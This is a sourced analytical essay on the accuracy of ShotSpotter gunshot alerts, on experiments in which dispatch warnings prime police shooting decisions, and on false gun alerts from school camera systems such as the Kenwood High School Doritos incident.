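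Such a test could also show whether the reviewers improve on the software. Tom Chittum, a company vice president, told the Associated Press that data from millions of incidents prove that human review adds accuracy. Morrison was not convinced. He had taken part in a 2022 study in which every human listener was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system working alone. He said he did not know whether the same would be true of gunshots, but he thought the company should test this.

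### What officers find

What officers find at the scene may not show whether an alert was correct. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's report *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those indicated a gun-related crime.

That is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The Inspector General's summary gives the 9.1% figure right after the number of alerts with a recorded outcome, which may explain why news reports disagree about the denominator. The larger percentage may be fairer because city records marked 8,379 alerts as duplicates, very close to the 8,346 without an outcome. Many of the missing outcomes may therefore belong to incidents that police had already recorded under another number.

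The Inspector General counted gun crimes rather than shots. The total includes 1,622 cases of reckless firing and 242 homicides, but also several hundred cases of unlawful gun possession, in which the person arrested may not have fired. By far the most common outcome, recorded for 29,480 alerts, was a catch-all code for "other police service".

The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the sampled months of 2022 and 2023. Public defenders in Brooklyn found that police had confirmed 16% of 62,000 alerts over nine years, according to The Record's article *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City*.

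In June 2023 the 940 alerts in New York divided as follows:

| Police finding | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

Officers spent about 427 hours that month on the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts. An unconfirmed alert took longer than an unfounded one, perhaps because officers who find a spent firework can stop looking, while those who find nothing have no obvious point to stop.

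### Why finding no casings does not show there was no shot

SoundThinking's main objection to these figures is that police often find no trace of a real shooting. Its paper *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that a shooter may pick up the casings, witnesses may leave or refuse to talk, and officers may have little time to search. (A revolver also doesn't eject its casings when fired.) The company adds that the same problems arise with 911 calls, and that critics are wrong to call every unconfirmed alert false.

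The objection is valid. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a set of gunshot recordings, makes this mistake when it reports a "true positive rate" of 13% for ShotSpotter. That term normally means the share of real gunshots that a system detects, but the 13% is the share of alerts that police confirmed. It would equal precision, the share of alerts that were for real gunshots, only if every unconfirmed alert was false.

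But the company assumes the opposite when it counts every alert as correct unless someone reports an error. It also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. That is true in the sense that a recording is evidence, but an alert cannot be used to prove its own accuracy.

The New York figures put limits on the answer. If every unconfirmed alert in June 2023 was false, the precision was 13%. If every one was a real shot, it was 95%. To narrow this range, we would need to know how often officers find evidence after a real shot. If false alerts are never confirmed, then

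precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real shots that leave evidence officers find

A confirmation rate of 13% implies a precision of 26% if officers find evidence after half of all real shots, and 65% if they find it after a fifth. None of the audits estimates how often officers find evidence after real shots. A city could roughly estimate this by firing test shots, leaving the casings where they fell and sending officers who did not know it was a test, though this would not account for shooters who pick up their casings.

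Another common statistic, that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported, may be inflated by false alerts. Edgeworth begins its audit with this Brookings Institution finding, which would make an automatic system very valuable. The Brookings researchers counted incidents using ShotSpotter data, and any false alerts in that data would look like unreported shootings, because people seldom call 911 about a shot that never happened. In New York, 73% of the confirmed shootings in June 2023 had also prompted a 911 call. That figure is probably too high as a guide to all shootings, since police accepted a 911 call as one form of confirmation.

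The remaining 33 confirmed shootings that month had no 911 call, and they are the audit's strongest evidence for the system's value. SoundThinking makes a similar case for Chicago, where it calculates that alerts led police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did during the Inspector General's study period. New York's officers also responded to alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than to 911 calls about outdoor shots. The police department thinks the true advantage is larger, because people may wait before calling. If faster help saves a few victims who would otherwise have bled to death, many wasted trips might be worth it. The trips may not reduce crime, however. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, quotes a recent review of studies that found no consistent reduction.

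### Stops, pat-downs and a shot at a youth with fireworks

An officer answering an alert has to be ready for a gunman even if most alerts lead to nothing. Chicago's rules gave alerts the same priority as gun crimes in progress and told officers to keep in mind that one or more offenders might be there. This advice is sensible for officers' safety, but it may also affect how they see anyone nearby, and researchers have tested this in shooting simulators.

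In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a gunshot alert fired at a youth who had fireworks. One incident is not enough to determine what the alert contributed. The officer may also have heard the fireworks, and a 911 caller could have made the same mistake as the system. But reviewers are supposed to filter out sounds such as fireworks, and an officer who has just been told of gunfire at an address has more reason to think the next bang is a shot.

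Stops are much more common than shootings. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts, 2.1% of the total, to at least one report of police stopping someone. Officers patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops is higher by an unknown amount because officers often recorded a stop under a different event number.

While searching for these unmatched stops, the investigators noticed that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as a reason for suspicion. The investigators read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert. In ten of them, officers cited how many alerts there had been nearby, either to help justify the stop or to explain what they did during it. One of the ten stops led to an arrest. In another, a man made a rude gesture and shouted at officers, who saw something heavy in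 his hoodie pocket. They wrote that the many alerts and gang activity nearby made them reasonably believe the object might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon.

Ten reports are too few to show how common this is, and the investigators chose the 72 from reports that already mentioned the system. The officers' reasoning still matters because US law lets them count an area's crime level toward the suspicion they need for a stop, although it is not enough alone. In signal detection terms, the officers in these reports are treating the number of alerts as a base rate and lowering their threshold to match. That is legitimate if most of the alerts were real. If many were fireworks, the false alarms have made people in the area look more dangerous, and the officers cannot tell which is the case.

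Police sometimes stop people on the basis of little more than a single alert. Max describes how police in Dayton, Ohio, went to the scene of an alert and found no casings, victims or witnesses. They still detained and searched Christopher Carter, who was walking nearby, and found methamphetamine but no gun. An Ohio appeals court found that they had detained and searched him solely because he was close to the alert.

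In *Space-Time Association between Gunshot Detection Alerts, Calls for Service, and Police Enforcement*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2025) examined whether police stops and arrests in Chicago cluster around gunshot detection alerts and 911 calls about gunfire. They used a Knox test, which counts the stops and arrests that occur close to an alert or call in both place and time, and compares that count with the number expected by chance. Stops and arrests clustered around both alerts and calls. The relative effect of alerts and calls was similar across racial groups in most comparisons, and the exceptions formed no clear pattern. Piza and colleagues conclude that gunshot detection may not create racial disparities beyond those already produced by the usual police response to gunfire.

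This is good evidence against the idea that officers react differently because a machine raised the alarm. But the system also increases how often police go out, so installing it may still increase the number of stops. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a study of St. Louis in which 911 calls about shots fell by about 30% after installation, but total police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80%. If an alert leads to a stop about as often as a call does, police will make many more stops near the sensors. Police generally ask for sensors where shootings are most common, and Max argues that the burden falls mainly on communities of color.

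### What the reviewer and the officer never learn

The reviewers who confirm gunshot sounds and the officers who are sent get little of the feedback that let people in the simulator experiments adjust to a machine's track record, and the feedback reviewers do get is lopsided.

If a reviewer dismisses a real shot that hit someone or led a neighbour to call 911, police will discover the shooting and have good reason to complain. New York's police notify the company immediately when they learn of a shooting it failed to report. If the reviewer instead publishes a firework as gunfire, officers will probably find an empty street and record the alert as unconfirmed. The company will hear nothing and count the alert as correct. A reviewer who learned only from reported errors would therefore hear about misses far more often than false alarms, and might gradually and unintentionally become more inclined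 to label sounds as gunfire.

New York's contract adds a financial reason to lean the same way. It measures the company's performance as

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

and sets a target of 90%. False alarms do not lower the score. They raise it, because they increase the number of published alerts. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. If it had also published 165 fireworks as gunfire, it would have scored 270 out of 300 and met the target. When the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees. There is no evidence that the company has told reviewers to publish more in response, and a flood of false alerts might cost it the contract. Still, the formula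 rewards a lenient threshold.

The reviewers' mistakes may also spread to the software. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, has said that feedback from humans improves the machine's classifications. If the company trains the software on reviewers' verdicts and a reviewer regularly mistakes a certain firework for a gun, the software could learn to do the same. The two would then agree more often without becoming more accurate, and the reviewer would be less likely to catch the software's errors because the reviewer makes the same ones.

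Officers see more than reviewers do, but they can seldom use what they see to judge whether an alert was real. They would expect an empty street after a false alarm, but also after a shooter fired once and drove away. SoundThinking argues that officers would quickly lose confidence in the system if it kept sending them on "dead-end calls", and that this has not happened in Chicago. But the cry-wolf effect depends on people recognising false alarms, and officers who believe that most unconfirmed alerts were real have no reason to lose confidence. Officers are also ordered to respond to every alert, so their continued responses do not show that they trust the system. Some departments have stopped using it. Matthews and colleagues cite the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, who abandoned it in 2011 after deciding that firecrackers and backfiring cars were wasting too much of deputies' time.

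The New York City Comptroller recommended in 2024 that the police department publish the share of alerts that end in confirmed shootings and develop a performance standard that takes unconfirmed alerts into account. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that it has limited ability to confirm a shooting when officers find no evidence, and that further investigation may show that some initially unconfirmed alerts were real. The auditors could not check how often that happens, because the department does not record it.

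## Police dispatch: what officers do when told of a gun

An officer usually receives a gunshot alert as a few words, before seeing anyone. Reports from 911 callers arrive the same way, and researchers have simulated them to test whether a warning of a gun makes officers more likely to shoot someone who doesn't have one. The warnings in these experiments represented human dispatch, not AI.

Dispatchers often warn officers that a suspect is armed. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) uses a newspaper's database of police shootings to estimate that dispatchers had told officers whether the suspect was armed in 55% of cases. Some warnings are wrong because the caller mistook a harmless object for a weapon, or invented a weapon to make the police come faster.

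### One trespass call, three versions

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the best-known experiment, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), with 306 working officers. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. Each officer, armed with a laser pistol, faced a blank simulator screen and heard a dispatcher report a possible trespass by a man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The others heard an update, chosen at random, saying either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

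A video then showed a man with a hand in his jacket pocket, facing the officer. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out either a phone, which he pointed as if to film, or a handgun, which he pointed as if to shoot.

| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot the man with a phone | Officers who shot the man with a gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

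The percentages are imprecise because each of the six combinations had only roughly 50 officers. The observed increase from 28% to 62% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 16 and 52 percentage points.

The false "cell phone" update did not stop anyone from shooting the man with the gun. Taylor noticed that officers fired much later if they had heard the update, though Police1 calls this observation anecdotal. The delay was harmless in a video, but a real gunman might have fired first.

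### Confirmation bias or sensible trust

Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias. He says people who are uncertain and short of time hold on to their first interpretation of an event and notice mainly what fits it, so an officer who expects a gun sees a fast hand movement as the start of an attack. According to Inlander's *Study*, when Taylor talked to the officers afterwards, they often cited the man's movement as the reason for their decision, and none mentioned the dispatcher.

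Another reading is that the officers sensibly used information they had reason to trust. In the experiment, the man was as likely to have a phone as a gun whatever the dispatcher said, but each officer met him only once and could not have known this. On a real call, a report of a gun surely makes a gun more likely.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how reliable such reports would have to be. If the update left discrimination unchanged, the increase from 28% to 62% means that the officers' threshold, c, fell by 0.89. The corresponding cut in β, the threshold expressed as a likelihood ratio, is

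factor = e^(d′ × change in c)

Every officer shot the man with the gun, so the results don't give an exact d′. If d′ was 2, the officers' response was reasonable as long as dispatchers report a gun at least about 6 times as often when the person has one as when the person doesn't. If d′ was 3, that ratio would have to be at least about 14. The actual ratio seems to be unknown, and Johnson and colleagues remark that hardly any research on police dispatch exists.

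Taylor's other evidence also doesn't show whether the officers were biased or sensible. They didn't mention the dispatcher, which suggests that they didn't notice the dispatcher's influence, but people can weigh information sensibly without being able to describe how. The "cell phone" result counts against the idea that officers always put their own safety first, as Taylor points out in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release. But a biased officer and a sensible one would both shoot less after hearing about a phone, so the result fits either explanation.

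The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the officers trusted the dispatcher about as much as they should, the best way to prevent these shootings is to improve the information dispatchers give. If they trusted the dispatcher too much, better information would help, but officers would still make avoidable errors. Taylor considers it unrealistic, and perhaps unreasonable, to expect officers to ignore what a dispatcher tells them.

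### A warning that was right three times in four

Johnson and colleagues controlled how reliable the warning was. They mainly tested whether a suspect's race affects decisions to shoot, but their design also isolates the effect of the word "armed". In their first study, 102 students and 51 police officers looked at photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet or soda can. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot", and then learned whether they had been right. Students did this 320 times and officers 160 times.

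Before each photograph, a message on the screen gave the man's race and sex. On half the trials it added that he was armed, which was true 75% of the time. When the message did not mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Participants knew only that the weapon information would generally be correct.

The table gives error rates for students and officers together, with d′ and c calculated from them.

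| Message | Armed men not shot | Unarmed men shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Armed" | 15.9% | 20.2% | 1.83 | −0.08 |
| No mention of a weapon | 22.0% | 14.7% | 1.82 | +0.14 |

The warning made people miss fewer guns and shoot more unarmed men. Their ability to tell armed men from unarmed men was practically the same with and without it, so on this measure the warning changed only their threshold for shooting.

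People also responded to the warning less than they should have. The odds that a man was armed were three to one after an "armed" message and one to three without it, so the best threshold was nine times lower after the message, but the drop in c corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. Participants may not have realised that a message without the word "armed" made a gun unlikely, but the "armed" message alone would have justified a factor of 3. These participants showed no priming overall, if priming means a greater shift than the alert's track record justifies.

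In a third study that repeated the test, 118 students shot 29.2% of unarmed men after a false "armed" message and 18.5% when the message did not mention a weapon. Officers shot 21.7% and 13.3%, respectively. Thresholds fell by a factor of about 1.7 for students and 1.9 for officers, both far less than a factor of nine.

### Readiness or perception

Error rates alone cannot show at what point in a decision the warning has its effect. Johnson and colleagues therefore also analysed how long people took to respond, using the drift diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices between two options. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries:

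new total = old total + drift × time elapsed + random noise

The person shoots if the total reaches the upper boundary and doesn't if it reaches the lower one. The starting point is where the total stands before the person sees anything, and it is closer to the upper boundary for someone already inclined to shoot. The drift is the average speed and direction of the total's movement as evidence comes in, up for a clear gun and down for a clear wallet. The threshold is the distance between the boundaries, which is larger for a cautious person. It differs from the response threshold in signal detection theory, which is a leaning toward one answer. A fourth quantity is the time spent on other things, such as moving a finger.

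Response times help to separate a head start from a change in drift, because a head start matters most for quick responses, while the effect of a change in drift grows for as long as the person looks.

After an "armed" message, the starting point moved away from "shoot" by about 7% of the distance between the boundaries, for students and officers alike. Johnson and colleagues had expected it to move toward "shoot", as it should if a warning only made people readier to shoot. But evidence built up faster toward "shoot" when the man had a gun, and more slowly toward "don't shoot" when he didn't. Both changes in drift were large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The third study found the same pattern.

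Johnson and colleagues suggest that the warning changed what people were looking for, so that they might ask whether the man was holding a gun rather than what he was holding. Several participants reported trying to ignore the warning. If they corrected for it in advance but it still affected how they interpreted the photograph, that could explain the odd starting point.

This is the most direct evidence on whether a warning of a weapon changes readiness or perception. It favours an effect that occurs while people look at the object, but it does not show that a wallet looked more like a gun. In the second study, 102 students saw no warnings but earned more points for shooting correctly in one block of trials and for holding fire correctly in the other. Rewarding shooting moved the starting point toward "shoot", as expected, but it also changed the drift, by more than the warning had in the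 first study. Points are unlikely to change what a wallet looks like, but they may well change how readily someone counts a dark shape as evidence of a gun, and a warning could do the same.

The size of the drift effect is also less certain than it looks. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of similar models of decisions in traffic, notes that when researchers estimate starting point, drift and threshold together, an error in one can offset an error in another. If the analysis put the starting point too far from "shoot", it would also have to overestimate the drift to fit the same responses. Johnson and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated data sets and recovered a known difference in starting point in 85 of them, which makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

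### Why the simulator produced a larger effect

A false gun warning increased shootings of unarmed men by 34 percentage points in Taylor's experiment and by 5.5 in Johnson's first study. Johnson's first study compared the warning with a message that made a gun unlikely, while Taylor's comparison group had no information about whether there was a gun. Johnson's third study is closer to Taylor's because students also completed a block of trials with no messages. They shot 20.7% of unarmed men in that block, 8.5 points fewer than after a false warning.

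The difference in realism probably matters. Taylor's officers faced one moving man who thrust something at them, while Johnson's participants judged hundreds of still photographs and received feedback after each. Johnson's participants also knew that the warning could be wrong, and it was wrong one time in four, whereas Taylor's officers had no particular reason to doubt the dispatcher. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites research in which people relied on an automated aid more appropriately once they knew how reliable it was, though Johnson's participants seem to have discounted the warning too much.

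The consequences of a mistake may indirectly explain some of the difference. An officer who hesitates in front of a real gun may die, while a student who misses one in a photograph only makes an error in an experiment. But all of Taylor's officers faced the same imagined danger, so that alone cannot explain why one group shot more than another. The danger may have led them to decide when the hand moved, before they could identify the object. At that moment, the dispatcher's message was some of the best evidence they had. This would fit the officers' own explanation that they reacted to the movement, as well as the later shots by those who expected a phone.

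Research on eye movements gives this idea some support. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 studies, reports that officers who make correct decisions tend to look efficiently at the right things, such as the object in the suspect's hand. But this may not be enough, because Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias* summarises an experiment in which anxious officers shot far more surrendering suspects, although anxiety barely changed where they looked. Nobody appears to have varied realism, stated reliability and danger separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

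### Other tests and real calls

Other tests of the effect have had mixed results. Before Taylor's experiment, Mitchell and Flin (2007) compared threatening and neutral briefings given before firearms simulations and found no significant effect on officers' decisions to shoot. Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, tested 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement. They answered a call about a man acting strangely, with or without a priming message, and the man then produced a gun or a phone. The message had no significant effect.

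The test by Potts and colleagues is too small to be strong evidence against Taylor's finding. If the volunteers were evenly divided, about 19 people in each group met the man with the phone. A study of that size would miss an effect as large as Taylor's roughly four times in ten.

A more recent simulator study does not show how a warning from dispatch affects officers, because it did not compare officers with and without one. *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions*, by Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, describes eight scenarios developed with Milwaukee police. Each began with dispatch information about the incident, such as shoplifting or a traffic stop, and this information was the same whether or not the suspect turned out to be armed.

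*Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) studied 20,764 real calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan. Calls reach call-takers almost at random, and some call-takers label similar calls "high priority" more often than others. Gillooly could therefore use these differences to separate the effect of the label from the seriousness of the call.

Officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call "high priority" at the scene when the call-taker's tendency to raise the alarm had led to that label. The effect was strongest for mental health calls. A warning can, it seems, shape an officer's assessment even after the officer has seen the situation, although some officers may have just kept the label they were given. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) notes that no one has tested whether such labels also lead officers to use more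 force.

### From a dispatcher's warning to a machine's

These results apply to AI alerts only if officers trust a machine about as much as a dispatcher. They may not notice that an alert came from a machine, since a person often passes it on, as with gunshot detection or the camera alert that led to the police stop at Kenwood High School. Officers who know that a system raises many false alarms might discount its alerts, as people in the cry-wolf experiments did.

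The alert would also have to be about as specific as Taylor's update, which described what the man appeared to have in his hand. A gunshot alert indicates only that someone nearby may have fired. That is weaker evidence about any particular person, so it should influence an officer less. The officer would also need to be short of time and unsure what the object is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that a reliable automated aid improved accuracy when the task was difficult but made no significant difference when it was easy.

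Experiments suggest that people follow machine advice in simulated decisions about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their answer. The robot's advice was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. But they were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so a machine's warning might affect decisions to shoot less than its reassurance affects decisions not to. Participants also judged each target before hearing the robot's opinion, whereas an officer hears the warning first.

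Officers may also receive a warning without the uncertainty that came with it. In 2014, a 911 caller in Cleveland reported someone pointing a pistol at people but said the gun was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile. The dispatcher passed on neither qualification. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had an airsoft pistol. Johnson and colleagues propose that dispatchers ask callers how confident they are and pass the answer on. A detector can supply a confidence score with every alert, but the score can help officers only if it is passed on to them.

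Even an officer who knows how uncertain a warning is may have to decide before seeing the object clearly. Taylor therefore recommends tactics that, where possible, give officers more time to assess the situation. In a later experiment with 313 officers, reported in *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (2021), Taylor found that officers made significantly better decisions about whether to shoot when they pointed the gun lower, and took only slightly longer to respond to a real threat.

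## School gun-detection cameras: an alert that outlived its cancellation

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, went to Kenwood High School to look for a person with a weapon and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos. The report of a weapon had started with an alert from software that scans the school's camera footage for guns. Safety staff had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

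The software, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's staff review any alert above a set threshold before it goes to the school. In Baltimore County, the school system's safety office then either validates the alert and notifies the police or cancels it. All 165 of the county's schools have had the software since spring 2024.

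### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen and three other football players were waiting outside for a ride home after practice. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it.

The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal did not notice a second text announcing the cancellation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026.

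At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the original footage. Because school was over for the day, the resource officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

The students allege that at least six police cars came and that officers with drawn guns ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. None of the students had a gun. WMAR-2 News reported that the officers afterwards gathered around the picture from the alert, and several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

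Two groups had therefore checked the picture before the principal opened it. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded it, and the safety office correctly rejected it in under two minutes, but the rejection didn't stop the alert.

### How the warning lost its uncertainty

The warning changed as people passed it on:

| Who | What they had | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Camera footage | A picture, with a 90% probability of a gun |
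| Omnilert's reviewers | The picture | A possible gun for the school system to check |
| Safety office | The picture | A cancellation |
| Principal | The original alert and video | The alert, without the cancellation |
| Resource officer | The principal's report | A call to the precinct |
| Patrol officers | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | |

The 90% figure comes from the students' lawsuit, and the wording in the last row comes from the school system's timeline. That wording doesn't indicate that a camera had raised the alarm or that three people had looked at the picture and seen no threat. An officer could easily take it to describe a call from an eyewitness and think that someone had seen a weapon, when the principal, the resource officer and the precinct were all relying on the same few seconds of video.

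A rough calculation shows how much the patrol officers were missing. Matthews reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. Suppose that 1% of forwarded alerts are real threats, and that the safety office wrongly cancels one real threat in ten and correctly cancels 99% of the harmless alerts. (Those two error rates are guesses.) The probability that a cancelled alert is real is then

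(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. The officers came prepared for a gunman, and in Taylor's simulator a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone.

Passing on the software's 90% score would not have helped much, because the number seems badly misleading. No more than 1% of the forwarded alerts needed the police, so if nine in ten alerts with that score were real threats, such scores could make up no more than about one in 90 of the forwarded alerts. Scores that high may be that rare, but it seems more likely that the score measures how closely an object resembles a gun and barely adjusts for how rarely anyone brings one to school.

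### A principal who was not supposed to decide

Under the official procedure, the principal had no role in verifying alerts. According to the school system's statement, staff outside the safety office receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". But a principal who gets a text about a possible gunman at their own school, with a video to examine, will naturally feel they have to decide something.

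Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system, and reported its findings in November 2025. School officials told the investigators that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records. The investigators also found that enlarging the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation text.

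Principals have little chance to learn from experience how often the system is wrong. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total is 3,000, the safety office has handled about four a day, while the average principal has seen one every six weeks. In this case, the safety office had cancelled the alert, and a principal with far less practice unknowingly overrode that decision.

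It is unclear whether automation bias played a part. The principal studied the video and still raised the alarm, and may have seen a gun because the software had reported one. But the principal also told investigators about trying to contact safety staff, and someone who was merely unsure might reasonably tell a police officer. If 1% of alerts are real, reporting every one makes sense as long as missing a gun is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which many people would accept at a school. After the cancellation, a miss would have to be about 980 times as bad to justify reporting the alert. The principal's only mistake may have been using the probability from before the cancellation.

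### Whether the system worked as intended

School officials and Omnilert both said after the incident that the technology had worked as intended, The Baltimore Banner reports. In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesman blames the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general's investigators emphasised the position and angle of his hand more. Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how much it looked like a gun. Allen, who saw it, said it looked like a bag of chips. The officers who agreed with him already knew he had no gun, so the safety office's verdict is better evidence that a person could tell the picture didn't show one.

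When the students sued, Omnilert apologised but again defended its process. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the system sends people anything that might be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Omnilert also said that everyone who received the alert was told when staff cancelled it.

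This is a fair defence of the software, since a detector with a very lenient threshold will produce many false alarms by design. It is weaker for the rest of the service, because Omnilert's own reviewers also forwarded the picture, and a cancellation notice does little good if people can miss it while looking at the alert.

The police called their response appropriate for the information they had, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. That claim is easier to accept for the officers in the patrol cars than for their department, because ten of its members had received the alert and its own representative had helped to cancel it. Nobody connected the call to the precinct with the cancellation.

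The inspector general also concluded that the system had shown no bias, because it looks for objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. Software that does not consider race could still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would help settle this. Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the teenagers had been white, which is not something that testing the software can show.

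### How many alerts are false

Baltimore County's figures appear to be the most detailed published for a school gun-detection system. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. So about 400 of every 10,000 flags went to the school system, and fewer than four of those required police.

The company's reviewers presumably did much of this filtering, which would mean they don't confirm everything the software shows them. But even after they have discarded 24 of every 25 flags, almost all the rest are harmless, because real guns at schools are so rare.

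The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews objects that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software had not necessarily misidentified a gun 99% of the time. Software that flags a replica is working roughly as designed, but a harmless replica is still a false alarm for a verifier who must decide whether to send armed police, because the verifier needs to know whether anyone is in danger.

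None of these figures shows how many real guns the system misses. A student injured in the fatal January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the shooter's handgun before he fired. No court has ruled on that claim, and a single shooting could not show how often the system misses guns.

### A clarinet that reviewers confirmed

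On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after the Kenwood incident, a similar system run by the company ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Unlike the reviewers at Kenwood, the human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown (Reason's *Brickbat*, 2025).

The student carrying the clarinet was wearing a military costume for a dress-up day. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) quotes a police report saying he held it "in the position of a shouldered rifle". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, an officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding,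 and found the boy and his clarinet.

The reviewers' mistake does not show that the alert primed them. Someone who saw a figure in camouflage with a long dark object at his shoulder might have thought of a rifle without an alert. Reviewers may also have doubted that it was a gun and sent the police anyway. Particle.news' *AI Alert Triggers Florida School Lockdown After Clarinet Is Mistaken* reports that ZeroEyes' co-founder, Sam Alaimo, defended the decision by saying it was better to dispatch officers than not to respond, which is an argument for a lenient threshold. The dispatchers' second look suggests that a person could recognise the instrument, but they had more time, and they had reason for doubt because the officer had searched and found nothing.

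The Florida reviewers misread the image, but their mistake was easier to correct than the one at Kenwood. The dispatchers had the image as well as the reviewers' verdict, and they were already in contact with the officer acting on that verdict. At Kenwood, the correction went by text to people who had received the original alert, but the officers who needed it were responding to a call from the precinct and examined the picture only after they had handcuffed Allen.

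### Getting a cancellation to everyone who needs it

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts and train senior staff and police twice a year. It also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It had already told administrators to take concerns directly to its senior safety or schools officials.

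On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High School in the same county after another Omnilert alert. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers moved students and searched the school but found no weapon. The principal told families that the police had ordered the sweep as a precaution, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down*. Under the county's procedure, the police respond only after the safety office validates an alert. So either the office had validated a false alarm, or the alert had again reached the police another way.

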